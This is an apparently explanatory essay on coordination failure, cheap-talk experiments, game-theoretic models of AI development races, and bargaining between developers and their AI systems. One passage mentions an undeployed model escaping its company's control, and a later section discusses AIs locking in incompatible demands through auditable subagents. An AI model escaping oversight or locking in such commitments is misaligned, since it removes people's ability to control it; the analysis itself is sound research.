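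It also matters that the news starts with one side. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate on the riskier and more rewarding course if messages rarely fail. With the developers' payoffs, a developer that receives a message needs only a two-thirds chance that its rival did too, so they could coordinate even if the mediator's messages failed independently almost a third of the time.

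More meetings don't necessarily solve the problem. According to *Faulty Communication*, coordination can still fail when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. A summit where every delegation hears the same pledge at the same moment can create common knowledge that a series of bilateral meetings cannot, though the delegations may still not believe the pledge.

### What people do without talking

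*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known test of strategic uncertainty. Undergraduates at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. Each player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. After every round the experimenters announced the lowest effort, and the group played again. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design and results in detail.

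Any level of effort is an equilibrium if all players choose it, and higher levels are better for everyone. Each player earns $1.30 if all choose 7 and $0.70 if all choose 1. But a player who chooses 7 while anyone else chooses 1 earns only $0.10.

The students' choices were widely scattered at first but dropped quickly. Within ten rounds, 72% had reached the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, so that a high choice carried no risk, and by the fifth round 96% of the players were choosing 7. When the cost returned, 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds. The students evidently understood which outcome was best, but their earlier near-perfect cooperation did not help them keep it.

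The same students also played in pairs (with one group of three), using the original payoffs. Among those who kept the same partner, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds, while the choices of those who changed partners every round showed no clear trend.

Suppose that a player expects the lowest effort among the others to be either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is better than choosing 1 if the lowest is more likely to be 7. In a pair, the player must be more than 50% sure that the other person will choose 7. In a group of 16, the player must be about 95% sure of each of the other 15, if they choose independently. This explains much of the difference between large groups and pairs, but not the difference between fixed and changing partners. A player with a fixed partner can accept a small loss now by choosing a high effort, because the partner may respond next time.

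Later research supports the effect of group size. *Some coordination problems are harder than others* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2023) describes higher average earnings in smaller groups as a robust finding. In a series of weakest-link experiments that included a preregistered replication, the economist Chris Starmer and his co-authors found that close-knit groups were very likely to reach the better equilibria. Their exploratory analysis suggested that members' beliefs about each other mattered more than concern for each other's earnings. This fits the idea that strategic uncertainty is the obstacle, though an exploratory analysis can't settle it.

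Large groups can still coordinate well. When Arno Riedl and his co-authors let players choose whom to interact with, even large groups reached full efficiency because high performers excluded low performers until they improved. AI developers can exclude a racing company from a pact, but exclusion doesn't protect them from what that company builds.

Van Huyck and his colleagues also ran games in which earnings depended on the group's median effort instead of its minimum. With three minor exceptions, groups of nine settled on the equilibrium that their first median choice had determined, whether high or low. One cautious player could no longer pull the whole group to low effort. Emissions are similar in that one laggard does limited damage, but countries also have an incentive to free-ride, which these players lacked.

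### Does talking help?

The players in those experiments could not tell each other what they intended. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) reports experiments in which pairs of players could send free, non-binding messages, which economists call cheap talk. In one game, the safe action earned 800 points whatever the other player did. The risky action earned 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise, so it made sense only for a player who was at least 80% sure that the other would choose it too.

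In the last 11 of 22 rounds, pairs reached the better outcome 0% of the time without messages, 53% when one player could send a message and 90% when both could. In another game in the same study, which had a separate cooperative strategy, one-way messages helped, but two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures.

The game theorist Robert Aumann had already raised an objection in 1990. In the opening table, even a developer that plans to race gains if its rival paces. It would promise to pace regardless of its plans, so the rival learns nothing from the promise. The game that Cooper and colleagues used can't test this, because a player who chooses the safe action gets 800 whatever the other player does and has no reason to mislead anyone.

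The economist Joseph Farrell took a different view. If A's promise convinces B, then B paces, and A gets 4 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it. Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, call such a message self-committing, because believing it gives the sender a reason to carry it out. Aumann's point is that the message isn't self-signalling, because a sender who intends to break its word would also want to be believed. Farrell thought the order of decisions might matter, since Aumann's criticism is compelling if the sender chose an action before sending the message, but much less clear if the sender is still deciding.

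Charness tested this in Barcelona with payoffs that happen to be the opening table on a different scale: 90 for joint cooperation, 80 for defecting alone, 70 for joint defection and 50 for cooperating alone. Players met a random, anonymous partner in each of ten rounds. Without messages, both cooperated in 21% of pairings. When one player first ticked a box on a sheet of paper to show what they intended to do, both cooperated in 84%. In two riskier versions, where a player needed to be 86% or 88% sure of the other, one-way messages worked about as well. (Charness gives 83% for the first of these, but the payoffs imply 86%.)

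The results also supported Farrell's suggestion about timing. When everyone knew that the sender had chosen an action before writing the message, 82% of senders still announced cooperation, but only about half of the choices made by these senders and their receivers were cooperative. Some groups cooperated almost throughout and others hardly at all. Charness found no statistically significant difference between the overall result and the result without messages.

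Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton got less encouraging results when they let both players send messages in a game of the kind Aumann described. Charness reports that talk raised the share of cooperative choices in their experiment from 19% to 42%. But even when both players had announced that they would cooperate, they did so only half the time, compared with 96% in the same experimenters' replication of the game from Cooper and colleagues. The incentive to mislead therefore seems to matter, as Aumann argued, but it doesn't make talk worthless. Charness's results could differ because of the one-way messages, the use of paper instead of computers or the people who took part.

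Ellingsen and Östling explain why talk can reassure people even when a sender might have reason to mislead them. They assume that people differ in how many steps ahead they think, and that people tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying. The simplest players act at random and honestly say so. A player who thinks one step ahead believes whatever the other says. A player who thinks two steps ahead expects to be believed, so they announce cooperation and then cooperate. But a one-step sender expects the receiver to act at random, so they choose the safe action. If the receiver could also speak, that sender might hear something reassuring. This may be why Cooper and colleagues found that two-way messages worked so much better than one-way messages.

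One-way communication can work better than two-way. *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, by Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, found one-way messages the most effective in an earlier experiment where players preferred different equilibria.

Charness's results are somewhat encouraging for AI developers, since the payoffs match those in the opening table. Across his three games, senders who announced cooperation before acting kept their word 94% of the time. That is just above the 92% that six developers would need from each other, although he tested only pairs, who played for small sums. An AI company that praises pacing after ordering its chips and planning its next training run is more like a sender who has already acted, as is a government that announces a climate target after approving new coal plants.

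Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of written message. Although 79% of senders announced cooperation, only about one in ten choices was cooperative. A developer whose rival promises to slow down therefore needs to know whether the rival would gain by racing if the developer slowed down. If so, the promise deserves little trust, even if the rival sincerely wants everyone to slow down.

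## When do models of the AI race allow both racing and restraint?

The payoff tables so far use assumed values for racing and pacing. Several formal models instead derive these values from how fast developers advance, how much they earn and how dangerous AI becomes. The models differ widely on whether rivals could hold back voluntarily.

### The first model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success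 at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

In this model, knowing more about capabilities generally raises the risk of disaster. With two teams, enmity (*e*) at 1 and the importance of capability (μ) at 2, there is no disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own, because both take full precautions. The formulas give a 33% chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both know both. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety only if it is weak, and weak teams rarely win. When capabilities are public, even a strong team cuts corners if its rival is close behind. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, however, when enmity is low and capability matters little. With *e* and μ both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own, though the risk is still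 lowest when neither team knows any capability.

Each set of conditions produces only one level of risk, so the teams have no safer equilibrium to move to. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to depart from the equilibrium when it is especially dangerous, but each team would then gain by cheating. The teams also choose only once, so none can respond when another cuts corners.

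### A race against a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that observe and respond to each other. Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total of its past development. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or institutions' readiness, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is above the threshold. It could then happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The other firm's capability does not affect the risk.

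A firm's profits grow at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at rate β when its rival's does. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance. They discount future profits at rate *r*, and neither ever wins the race outright.

Under the racing strategy, a firm develops at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level race until they reach the threshold and then move along it at speed *g*. If they are somewhat above it, they pause until safety catches up. A firm that is behind races to draw level, while the leader chooses the best moment to stop and wait. Fudenberg and Koh count a pair of strategies as an equilibrium only if each is a best reply to the other from every position, including positions the firms would not reach by following those strategies.

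Suppose α − β is 0.1 a year, *g* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.15, and the danger is the same everywhere above the threshold. If both firms pace along the threshold, profits grow by 5% a year without risk, so each firm is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 times its current annual profit. If both race, profits grow by 10% a year but disaster strikes at a yearly rate λ, so each firm is worth 1/(0.05 + λ) times its current annual profit. Both firms therefore do better by pacing if λ exceeds 5% a year.

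That doesn't mean they will pace. Fudenberg and Koh prove that there are two separate cutoffs:

- The pacing strategies are an equilibrium if λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 5% here.
- The racing strategies are an equilibrium if λ is at most (1 − *g*)α.

The second cutoff depends on α itself as well as on the difference between α and β. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, it is 15%. Racing is then the only one of the two equilibria below 5%, both exist from 5% to 15%, and only pacing survives above 15%. (When the danger varies with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same.)

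The cutoffs differ because a firm loses more by slowing down when its rival keeps racing. A firm that paces gives up (1 − *g*)α in growth. It gets (1 − *g*)β back only if its rival also paces, because the rival then erodes its profits more slowly. The middle region is wide when β is large, that is, when each firm's progress greatly erodes the other's profits.

### Why the middle region is a coordination failure

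Suppose λ is 10%. Each firm is worth 10 if both pace and 6.7, a third less, if both race. Both firms know this, but racing is still an equilibrium. This is coordination failure in the strict sense, because the firms prefer the same equilibrium and neither can reach it alone. The Trust region of Roussel and colleagues has the same structure.

The firms would face a different problem if they had to choose permanent speeds at the start. If they also started level at the threshold, each firm would be worth the following to its owners.

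| | Rival always paces | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm always paces** | 10 | 3.3 |
| **Firm always races** | 20 | 6.7 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. As in the repeated games described earlier, the firms escape it because each can see the other speed up and respond at once. A firm that breaks away from joint pacing would get 20 if the other firm did not respond. Because the other firm does respond, it gets 6.7, which is less than the 10 it would get from joint pacing.

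Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sustain permanent pacing by threatening to race forever if either departs from it. The threat is credible only because racing is also an equilibrium, and it helps deter departures because both firms want to avoid racing.

In one of their numerical examples, a firm with a small lead is worth 0.345 times its current profit rate if it races immediately. If it slows until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, it is worth 0.340 times that rate. According to their formulas, it is worth about 0.370 times that rate if it slows and both firms pace once they are level. So whether the leader should slow down depends on what it expects to happen when the rival catches up.

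When two firms are level and one keeps racing, the other can't make the world any safer by slowing down, because the danger then depends only on the firm that is still racing. A country that cuts its emissions, by contrast, makes the world at least slightly safer.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get, according to Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026). In the middle region, firms that can observe each other can pace without an outside enforcer if each expects the other to pace. If they are already racing, they need a reason to start expecting this.

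Below the lower cutoff, both firms do better by racing, so they have nothing to coordinate on. With λ at 4%, racing is worth 11.1 to each firm and pacing is worth 10. But the chance of disaster within ten years is about 33%, and the firms count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about other people's losses, they would be willing to pace at lower levels of danger.

Even firms that expect each other to pace may race for too long to make pausing worthwhile. In the example with λ at 10%, pausing is worth it only if safety will catch up within about 3.2 years. If both firms race from the threshold for longer than that, the wait becomes so long and dangerous that both prefer to keep racing.

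The safest outcome isn't always the most profitable one either. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when *r* + λ is below α, as it is here, the firms have another equilibrium that is more profitable for both than pacing. They take long turns at risky development, and each holds back during the other's turn. An agreement that suits both firms could therefore still endanger everyone else.

### Faster safety progress and hidden models

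Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.2, the regions change as follows.

| Speed of safety progress (*g*) | Only racing | Both | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 5% | 5% to 15% | above 15% |
| 0.7 | below 3% | 3% to 9% | above 9% |
| 0.9 | below 1% | 1% to 3% | above 3% |

If λ is 4%, increasing *g* from 0.5 to 0.7 makes pacing possible, but racing remains an equilibrium. Better safety research therefore gives the firms a new coordination problem. Increasing *g* to 0.9 removes the racing equilibrium. But if the danger starts at zero and grows steadily and slowly enough with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

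More patient firms are also easier to keep from racing if the danger grows with distance, because they give more weight to the high risks late in a race. Patience does not affect the cutoffs when the danger is constant.

So far each firm has known its rival's capability exactly. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models internally and deploy them after a fixed lag, where rivals see only the deployed models. A firm can then race in secret during the lag. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead that the rival can't close.

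In the middle region, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is below a certain limit. With the same numbers as before, their formula gives a limit of about one year when λ is 6% and nearly six years when λ is 10%. When λ is 15% or more, firms can sustain pacing at any lag. Secrecy therefore does the most damage where pacing is only slightly better than racing. The limits would be a tenth as long if profits, discounting and danger all ran ten times as fast, so the figures in years are not estimates for AI.

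Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as those from the testing organisation METR, could shorten or eliminate the lag. That would make pacing possible in more cases, but racing would remain an equilibrium. Their analysis also assumes that a model creates neither profit nor risk before deployment, so it leaves out some dangers of hidden models. A company may use an undeployed model to speed up its own research, and the model could escape the company's control.

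Information about rivals is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model but helpful in Fudenberg and Koh's. In the first model, teams learn who is ahead and make only one decision, so a close rival gives them a reason to take risks. In the second, firms learn whether a rival is keeping to the pace and can punish it if it isn't.

### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two states compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and wins a prize *V* if the AI turns out to be safe, which has probability π. If it isn't safe, both states suffer a loss *D*. When the winner takes everything, the two states can expect:

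- leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected harm from disaster is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels when the state compares the two. A state therefore prefers to lead whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however bad the disaster would be.

Let π be 0.8, *I* be 1, *V* be 4 and *D* be 20. The leader expects to lose 1.8 and the follower expects to lose 4, so each state rushes to deploy something it expects to make it worse off. If *D* doubles to 40, the expected losses rise to 5.8 for the leader and 8 for the follower, but leading is still better by 2.2. Tan calls the range of prizes for which states race despite expecting to lose the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this region, which runs from 1.25 to 6.25 when *D* is 20 and from 1.25 to 11.25 when *D* is 40.

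A state that considers itself more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 0.80 and its rival's with probability 0.75. With *D* at 20, going first reduces the expected loss from disaster by 1, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even if the prize were worthless. The disaster no longer cancels out when the state compares going first with letting its rival do so, and a larger *D* makes it more eager to go first. Amodei reasons similarly when he says that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

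Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change these payoffs. A limited AI disaster wouldn't stop the race either unless it led governments to change them. One remedy is to make the leader put up collateral worth twice *D*, which it loses if it deploys without independent safety certification. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much against global ruin, though smaller sums would still help. Another remedy is to share the prize with the follower. In the example with *D* at 20, the follower would need to receive about 44% of it for the leader to wait as long as would be best for the two states together.

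Verification has mixed effects in Tan's account. A state that can see its rival is years from deployment has time to be careful. But if it sees that the rival is about to deploy, it may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### Why the models disagree about voluntary pauses

Tan mainly compares leading with following. Somebody deploys in both cases, so the comparison leaves out what happens if both states wait. Suppose waiting together is worth 0 and each state has an even chance of being first if both try to deploy. With *V* at 4 and *D* at 20, a state that expects its rival to wait gets 0 by waiting and −1.8 by deploying. If it expects its rival to deploy, it gets −4 by waiting and an average of −2.9 by deploying. This is an assurance game, and waiting is better if the state is at least 38% sure that its rival will wait. If *D* is 40, that threshold falls to 16%. The size of the disaster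 drops out of the comparison only if the state is certain that its rival will deploy.

With *V* at 10 and *D* at 20, deploying against a rival that waits is worth 3, while a joint rush is worth −0.5 on average. The states then face a prisoner's dilemma, and a voluntary pause fails even if they trust each other. So under Tan's payoffs, a pause has a better chance inside the suicide region than just above it, where the prize is large enough for the leader to profit from deploying.

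Tan replies that the model describes a race already under way, in which each state takes its rival's acceleration for granted. Tan contrasts it with the model in a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, where the players choose before the race starts and mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The assumption that the rival will accelerate may well describe how Washington and Beijing see each other. But a pause agreement would be meant to change that expectation, so a model that takes it as given can't show that the agreement would fail.

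A decisive prize is a stronger reason for pessimism. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can always retaliate against a rival that breaks away, but states can't if the first to deploy AGI dominates all the others, as Tan assumes.

Developers may also be unable to respond for more ordinary reasons. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each choose a fixed share of their computing power for capabilities research. Each lab wants to arrive first and bears only part of the danger its speed creates. The labs take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. The figures are illustrative, and the 75% comes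 from the AI Futures Project's judgement, not from data.

Because the shares are fixed, no lab can make its restraint conditional on what the others do. If one lab slows to the coordinated pace alone, the others slow only part of the way, so its pledge achieves much less than a common rule. Gan also finds that the labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. Immediate publication is a much bigger step than letting inspectors report each lab's pace.

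Whether a pause can be reversed also matters. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, and the danger ends once both firms have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the danger outweighs the profit from advancing alone. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will want to stop too. If firms learn of a stop slowly enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium again, because the firm that stopped would fall behind and remain in danger until its rival noticed.

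A permanent stop also has a disadvantage, because at lower levels of danger a firm would keep racing if its rival stopped for good. Firms that can resume racing can deter each other from racing at those levels, which is why the middle region exists in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. An agreement that lets each side resume if the other cheats may therefore be easier to sustain than a permanent ban.

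Firms may also doubt that their rivals are rational. In a version of the model in *Racing to Ruin*, stopping immediately would be best for both firms, but each suspects that the other might never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring can worsen outcomes before improving them, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

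## What happens when everyone wants an agreement but not the same one?

Two sides can trust each other and still want different terms, as in the game with rules X and Y. Even if they can discuss those terms, each may refuse the other's proposal and hold out for a better one.

In 1991 the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* that disagreement over terms was the main difficulty in international communications. An outcome lies on the Pareto frontier if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. In Krasner's account, governments disagreed about which point on the frontier to choose, whereas two racing developers are stuck in an outcome they both dislike. The governments' relative power largely decided which point they ended up at. They created joint rules for allocating radio frequencies, where no state could get its way alone,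 but not for radio broadcasting or satellite observation of the Earth, where power was unequal and they disagreed on basic principles.

### Two fair rules and no deal

Suppose two sides can agree on any point on the line *u*₂ = 10 − *u*₁/2, where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are their gains over having no agreement. Economists have proposed several rules, called bargaining solutions, for choosing a point on such a line.

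| Rule | What it selects | First side | Second side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | the largest product of the two gains | 10 | 5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | gains in proportion to the most each side could get | 10 | 5 |
| Egalitarian | equal gains | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Utilitarian | the largest total | 20 | 0 |

If the first side insists on the 10 it would get under Nash's rule, only 5 remains for the second. If the second side insists on the 6.7 it would get from equal gains, the two claims can't both be met and both sides get zero. Either rule would have left both sides better off, and neither side asked for more than a reasonable rule would give it.

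*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares these four rules on five properties that economists commonly want, and each rule lacks at least one. Nash's rule, for example, can leave one side worse off when the available gains increase. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules depend on the units used to measure each side's gains. If the second side's units were half as large, the line would become *u*₂ = 20 − *u*₁ and equal gains would be 10 each, which is the same agreement that Nash's rule selected in the original units. So the two sides disagree partly about how to compare a gain to one with a gain to the other.

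### AI agents with different ideas of fairness

Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where parties disagree about which principles to use in choosing among outcomes that would benefit them all. They worry that companies will separately train AI systems to negotiate for them, and that these systems will follow incompatible principles.

Their simplest example is an uneven battle of the sexes, in which two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. Bach is worth 4 to the first player and 1 to the second, Stravinsky is worth 2 to each, and going to different concerts is worth nothing. Bach gives the larger total, but Stravinsky benefits both players equally. Choosing the concert by a coin toss that both can see gives the largest product of expected gains (3 × 1.5 = 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert).

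The earlier game with rules X and Y was easier to resolve because its two equilibria were mirror images. A visible coin toss would give each company 3.5 on average and be acceptable under any rule that treats the companies alike. If the companies chose without consulting each other, they would each average about 2.7.

Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents in four games, using two learning methods. One method makes an agent anticipate how its partner will learn. The other is a form of tit-for-tat, in which an agent cooperates according to a welfare function (a formula for scoring outcomes, such as the total gain) and punishes a partner that departs from it. When they paired agents that had trained separately, the agents typically cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and another game with one obvious way to cooperate. In the other two games, different ways of cooperating favoured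 different players. There, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if they followed the same welfare function, and much worse if they followed different ones.

In one of the uneven games, where agents collected coins on a grid, tit-for-tat agents sometimes punished a partner for cheating when it was trying to follow a different fair principle. Governments can make the same mistake if they treat a rival's insistence on different terms as proof that it doesn't want an agreement.

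More flexible agents did better. Each had a set of acceptable welfare functions and picked again at random when it noticed its partner was following a different one. In the repeated concert game, coordination failed only when the two sets had nothing in common. But an agent that accepts either of two welfare functions ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on, so each side would prefer that the other be flexible, even though flexibility makes agreement more likely. The agents also knew each other's payoffs, whereas negotiators often have reason to hide theirs.

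### Why a long future can delay agreement

Repeated play can support restraint because a cheater loses future cooperation. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that a long future also gives states more reason to hold out for better terms. In his model, two states prefer different deals and bargain until one gives in and accepts the other's choice. They then enforce that deal in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where any cheating ends cooperation for good.

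Before bargaining, the states consider which deals would last. A deal is easier to enforce if the states care more about the future, detect violations faster, gain less from cheating and lose more when cooperation ends. They have a reason to hold out for the deal they prefer only if both deals would last. If only one would last, there is nothing to bargain over, and if neither would, they have no reason to bargain seriously.

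In Fearon's numerical example, a state gets 1 a year from the deal it prefers, 0 from the other and −5 while there is no deal. Both states discount the future at 10% a year, so getting the preferred deal permanently is worth 1/0.1 = 10 more than getting the other one. Each year of holding out leaves a state 5 worse off than giving in would. A state is therefore indifferent between holding out and giving in if its rival gives in at a rate of 5/10 = 0.5 a year. In equilibrium both states give in at that rate, so a standoff lasts one year on average and has a 63% chance of ending within the first year.

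With a discount rate of 5%, the better deal is worth 20 more, but holding out still costs 5 a year. Each state now gives in at a rate of 0.25 a year, and a standoff lasts two years on average. With a discount rate of 1%, it lasts ten years on average. Once a standoff has begun, the expected cost of waiting equals the expected gain, so on average neither state does better than if it had given in at once.

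A state may also hold out to prove that it can afford to. Fearon considers states that know their own yearly cost of having no deal, but know only that the other's lies somewhere between 1 and 2. At a discount rate of 10%, a state with a cost of 1.5 is prepared to wait about four years, and one with a cost of 1.1 about seventeen. His formula implies an average standoff of about three years, which doubles if the discount rate halves. (Fearon gives an average of about ten years, but that appears to be how long the more stubborn state would have waited. The standoff ends when the other state gives in.)

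The model's weakest assumption is that only two deals are possible. If states can propose any compromise and know each other's costs, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. If they don't know these costs, some equilibria still involve long delays, so Fearon concedes that theory gives no clear answer.

The Kennedy Round of trade talks, which ended in 1967, fits Fearon's account. The crucial concessions came only when the US government's authority to negotiate was about to expire. Fearon notes that self-imposed deadlines have mostly failed to get trade negotiators to make their best offers. He relies on cases like this one, without a systematic test, and accepts that technical complexity and domestic politics also slow negotiations.

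In the case studies Fearon cites, negotiators argued much more about terms than about cheating. He warns that this may be misleading, because governments that expect cheating don't bargain seriously. On climate, governments can estimate each other's emissions fairly well, and they have argued for decades about who should cut. On AI, the shortage of serious talks could mean that nobody expects a limit to hold. If so, better verification might bring disputes over terms into the open.

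Fearon also finds that states agree sooner if the gains from cooperation will be short-lived. The parties should therefore hold out less over a two-year limit on AI development than over a permanent one, though they would have to bargain again when it expired. He assumes that the harm from having no deal stays constant. But in an AI race the danger may grow while the parties hold out, and a developer that is catching up may expect better terms next year.

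### Rushing to commit

A side that makes itself unable to compromise can sometimes get more than any fair rule would give it. On the line *u*₂ = 10 − *u*₁/2, the first side could bind itself to reject anything below 15. The second side could then get at most 2.5, which is still better than nothing. If the second side instead bound itself first to reject anything below 8, the first could get at most 4. But if each side commits before learning of the other's commitment, no agreement can meet both demands, and both get zero.

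Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that agents who choose entirely by expected consequences may want to commit as early as possible, and that committing too soon can be disastrous. He thinks that building advanced AI and letting it modify itself may create such a race. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, notes that AIs might be able to make unusually credible commitments, for example by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. This could help two AIs cooperate when each promises to do so only if the other makes the same promise, but it could also let them lock in incompatible demands.

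*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post about superintelligent AI, accepts that two sides who commit blindly could destroy each other, but denies that time pressure forces them to commit before thinking it through. This is a good objection to the claim that such a disaster is inevitable. Still, in the example the second side gets 8 if it successfully commits first and at most 2.5 if the first side does, so it has some reason not to wait.

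Governments and companies can bind themselves only more weakly. Governments can pass laws, and both can stake their reputations on a demand, but they can usually still back down with some harm to themselves. That makes a permanent clash less likely, but whoever seems least able to back down still has an advantage. A waiting period before commitments became binding would let both sides see that their demands were incompatible and withdraw them.

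### Does bargaining over the rule help?

Two sides that favour different bargaining solutions could agree on a way to combine them, which economists call meta-bargaining. Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, credit Eric van Damme with the first model of it.

*The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) describes a game in which each side names a bargaining solution and claims what that solution gives it. If the claims are incompatible, neither side may receive more than it has claimed, each applies its solution again to the outcomes that remain, and the process repeats. Van Damme proved that if the sides may name only solutions with certain properties, Nash's is the only one that is an equilibrium choice in every two-person bargaining problem.

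That doesn't help the two sides in the worked example. In the first round, the first side claims 10 and the second claims 6.7. Among the outcomes that remain, Nash's rule still picks (10, 5) and equal gains still picks (6.7, 6.7), so the claims never change and never become compatible. Van Damme's theorem avoids this deadlock by allowing only solutions that don't depend on the units in which each side measures its gains, which excludes equal gains. The second side could reasonably object that its principle is excluded before play begins.

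The second side could also propose a different game. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* describes one in which only the egalitarian solution is always an equilibrium, and *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) concerns games that favour the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. If the first side expects 10 from van Damme's game and the second expects 6.7 from the egalitarian one, they will disagree about which game to play for the same reason they disagreed about the terms.

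A compromise procedure looks more promising. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) describes one that repeatedly raises what the two sides would get if talks failed, until those payoffs reach the Pareto frontier. A simple version would guarantee each side the lower of the two amounts that the competing rules give it, which in the example is 6.7 for the first side and 5 for the second. Repeating this with the remaining gains brings the sides to (8, 6).

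Both sides do much better with (8, 6) than with nothing. But the second side could do even better by announcing a more self-serving principle. If it claimed that fairness required its gain to be twice the first side's, that principle would give (4, 8), and the same procedure would end at about (5.7, 7.1). The first side could exaggerate too. Such a procedure can prevent a breakdown once both sides accept it, but it also gives each side a reason to choose its principle strategically.

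A meta-bargaining rule shifts the disagreement to whether to accept the rule, unless both sides have some other reason to accept it. They might already be bound by a law that prescribes it, or they might adopt it before they know which side it will favour. Voting rules have the same limitation, because a government that can predict the vote knows whether it will like the result before it accepts the rule.

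### Developers who choose rules for their systems

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges applies this problem to developers whose AI systems may one day bargain with each other over very high stakes. He argues that making each system highly intelligent and getting it to do what its developer wants wouldn't be enough to prevent conflict. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to avoid nuclear war, yet they came close to one during the Cuban missile crisis.

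People from different societies also differ on what counts as an acceptable deal. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Torges cites a study of fifteen small-scale societies whose average offers ranged from 25% to 57%, compared with 42% to 48% among Western university students. AI systems trained separately might also differ in which deals they accept.

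The developers could leave the systems to work out a common rule, but any rule would favour one system over another. So the systems would have to bargain over which rule to use, and then over how to settle that dispute. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". He thinks developers would do better to agree in advance on compatible training methods or build one system together.

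He gives several reasons why the developers might fail to agree. If one visibly chooses first, the other does best to adapt, just as someone who knows which concert a friend has gone to does best to go there too. But in a close race, each may commit before seeing the other's choice. If they release one version after another, each may accept a clash now to make the other adapt later, much like the holding out in Fearon's model. Agreement is nearly certain only if one developer is clearly ahead, and that developer may be able to dictate the terms anyway.

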